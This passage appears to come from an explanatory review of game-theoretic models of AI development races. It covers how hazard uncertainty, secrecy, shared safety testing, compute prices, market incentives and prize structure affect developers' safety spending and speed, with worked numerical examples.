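- Above 10%, permanent racing breaks down, because a firm with a lead would gain by briefly holding back even if its rival didn't.

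More danger therefore encourages restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model but makes no difference in Tan's, where the first deployment ends the game. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can slow down, see whether the rival does the same, and speed up again if it doesn't.

In the model, both firms know the hazard, but we can also use its formulas to see how uncertainty about the hazard would change the result. Suppose firms discount future profits at 12% a year. Keeping pace with safety research is then worth 1/(0.12 − 0.05), or about 14.3 times current annual profit. Racing with a hazard of 6% is worth 1/(0.12 − 0.10 + 0.06), or 12.5 times current annual profit, so the firms can agree to slow down.

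If the hazard is instead either 3% or 9%, with equal probability, racing is worth either 20 or 9.1, or about 14.5 on average. This is slightly more than the firms get by slowing down, so the agreement collapses even though the average hazard hasn't changed. The value of racing is convex in the hazard, meaning that a firm gains more from a hazard 3 points lower than it loses from one 3 points higher.

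If the firms could find out whether the hazard was 3% or 9%, they could race at 3% and slow down at 9%. That would be worth about 17.1 years' profit on average, so each firm should be willing to pay up to 2.6 years' profit for the information.

Secrecy also makes restraint harder. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms whose progress stays hidden until they deploy it, so a firm that breaks an agreement can build a lead before its rival reacts. With the same numbers and a known hazard of 6%, their formula implies that firms can sustain the slower pace if progress stays hidden for at most about three years. At a hazard of 5.5%, the limit is about a year and a half. If the hazard is at least 10%, secrecy doesn't prevent an agreement.

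### Letting somebody else run the test

In the worked example with a 30% chance of danger, the developer paid 5 for a test that saved it 18 on average. Now suppose two developers use the same technique, so one test would be enough for both, and the result will be public.

Each now gains 13 by testing and 18 if only the other tests. If they decide at the same time without talking, neither can count on the other to test. In the symmetric equilibrium, each tests with a probability of 72%, which makes the other indifferent about testing. The chance that neither tests is 8%, and the chance that both pay for the test is 52%. With ten developers, each tests with a probability of only 13%, and the chance that nobody tests rises to 24%.

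Rivalry discourages expensive tests more than cheap ones. If a test cost 25, neither of two developers would buy it alone, even though it would save them a combined 36. They could solve this by splitting the cost.

Developers may also delay when they can see what others are doing. A rival's test turns technical uncertainty into external uncertainty, which gives other developers a reason to wait.

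*Strategic Experimentation* (Bolton and Harris, 1999) analyses this problem when several people try the same risky option and can all see the results. They tend to experiment too little because each relies on the others' results. But each also has a reason to experiment more, because an encouraging result today may lead the others to continue, and everyone can then learn from their experiments too.

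When a developer publishes a test result, others can protect themselves without paying to repeat the test. If a rival's accident would harm the developer too, the developer has its own reason to publish a warning. But publishing a good result may help a rival release sooner. Suppose that would cost the developer 20 in lost sales. Good results come up 70% of the time, so a rule requiring the developer to publish every result would cost it 14 on average. That is more than the 13 it gains from the test, so it wouldn't run the test.

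A rule that covered only warnings would avoid this problem if rivals didn't know that the developer had run the test. If they did know, they could infer from its silence that the result was good. Sharing the cost of the test as well as the results is more reliable, because rivals then help pay for the information they get.

### Limiting computing power

The remaining models take the danger as given and cover only how competition affects spending. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) reports a finding by Bueno de Mesquita et al. (2026) that splitting an industry among more developers shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. In their model, developers may sacrifice safety because they want to finish first.

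*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) shows why safety doesn't always improve when developers have fewer resources to race with. In its model, developers buy computing power and divide it between performance, which helps them win, and safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster that hurts everyone. When computing power gets more expensive, they buy less of it for both purposes.

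If a developer uses Xₚ for performance and Xₛ for safety, its performance is proportional to Xₚ^β, and its odds of avoiding a disaster are proportional to

Xₛ^α × Xₚ^(−θβ)

α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with computing power, and θ measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance improves. Multiplying the computing power used for safety and for performance by the same number c multiplies the odds of avoiding a disaster by c^(α − θβ). Cutting both by the same proportion therefore makes a disaster less likely only if θ is greater than α/β.

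Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a higher price makes developers cut what they use for safety and for performance to a quarter of its previous level. If θ is 2, their odds of avoiding a disaster double, because they build much weaker systems, which are easier to make safe. If θ is 0.5, the odds fall by 29%, because the cut in safety work lowers the odds more than the weaker performance raises them.

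Developers could respond to a higher price by changing the division as well as the total, so Jensen and colleagues solved the full model numerically. They found that, for identical developers, a higher price makes everyone safer exactly when θ is greater than α/β. They checked this in many cases but didn't prove it.

They also considered subsidizing computing power for just one developer. A very large subsidy makes a disaster unlikely, since the developer can win easily and still do plenty of safety work. A smaller subsidy may make a disaster more likely by intensifying the race. Even subsidizing a developer that takes safety more seriously can backfire, because its rival may do less safety work to keep up. The case for a very large subsidy depends on the prize being fixed. If better performance were valuable for its own sake, the winner might spend the extra computing power on performance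 instead of safety.

### When safety attracts customers

Competition can also encourage safety spending if unsafe products cost their sellers money. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models a provider that sells access to an AI model to several competing firms. For example, the firms might be travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers bad advice about cancellations. The agencies pay for these mistakes, and either the agencies or the provider can reduce the mistakes by collecting more safety training data. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks.

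An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from the others. Taking customers benefits the agency but not the industry, so agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profit. Suppose five agencies offer fairly similar services (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), the provider does little safety training, and doubling the training data halves the accidents. Tsoy's formulas then imply that each agency uses 53% more safety data than would be best for the industry. This is still 3% less than would be best for the industry and its customers together, because customers benefit from cheaper and more plentiful services.

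More competitors can still reduce safety. Each of the five agencies uses about 17% less data than it would with only one competitor, because it spreads the cost over fewer sales.

The provider has a weaker incentive to spend on safety. Its safety training helps every agency, but it recovers only part of the benefit because it has to bargain with each agency over fees. It may therefore spend too little even when the agencies together would be willing to pay for more. A minimum safety standard raises spending in Tsoy's model, although a very strict one could make agencies stop using AI or drive the provider out of the market.

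Unlike Tan's developers, each of Tsoy's agencies can avoid losses from accidents by making its own product safer. In a race where all developers would suffer the same catastrophe, a developer's precautions also protect its rivals, but it earns nothing in the market for protecting them.

### How much of the speed comes from the prize?

Gan's paper on prizes uses the same scenario as the earlier papers on risk ceilings and computing power, but with three companies instead of one. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to use for capability research, and 5% always goes to safety. Finishing earlier gives a company a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company ruins all three.

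In the main case, finishing a month earlier is worth 2.75% of a company's expected payoff. Of this, 0.25% comes from receiving the money sooner and 2.5% from a better chance of winning. The company bears only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, so it will slow down only if another month of delay would reduce its total hazard over the period by at least 3 × 2.75%, or about 8.3%. If a rule delayed all three companies together, a reduction of only 0.25% would be enough to justify the month, because one of them would still win the prize and together they would bear all of the hazard.

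| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of development | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Same, but each counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Same as the first row, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

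The two causes of racing reinforce each other, so the prize's share of the danger depends on which cause we remove first. Gan averages the two orders and attributes 65% of the difference between racing and the common rule to the prize if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, and 44% if it is 25%.

Gan assumes that racing companies spend half of their computing power on capability research, then sets how much the prize rewards speed so that the model matches this assumption. These percentages therefore aren't independent evidence that prizes drive the race. The common rule also maximises only the companies' joint payoff and ignores what customers would lose by waiting almost six years.

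If one company alone cuts its capability research to the level in the common rule, it achieves about a quarter of the rule's benefit and probably loses the prize. Its rivals cut their capability research from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 57%.

Requiring more safety work has a similar problem. If every company had to devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, but the companies would respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75%. Under a common rule with the same safety requirement, it would be 4%. Gan uses this to assess the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed, so in the model it can reduce the danger without slowing the race.

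Gan finds that if all companies published their capability research immediately, they would voluntarily slow to the pace of the common rule. No company could then get ahead, so moving faster wouldn't help it win the prize. Each company's research would also bring forward the finishing date and the hazard for everyone, so the company would weigh the full hazard against each month saved. In practice, companies would probably publish late and keep some results private, and foreign rivals could use whatever they published.
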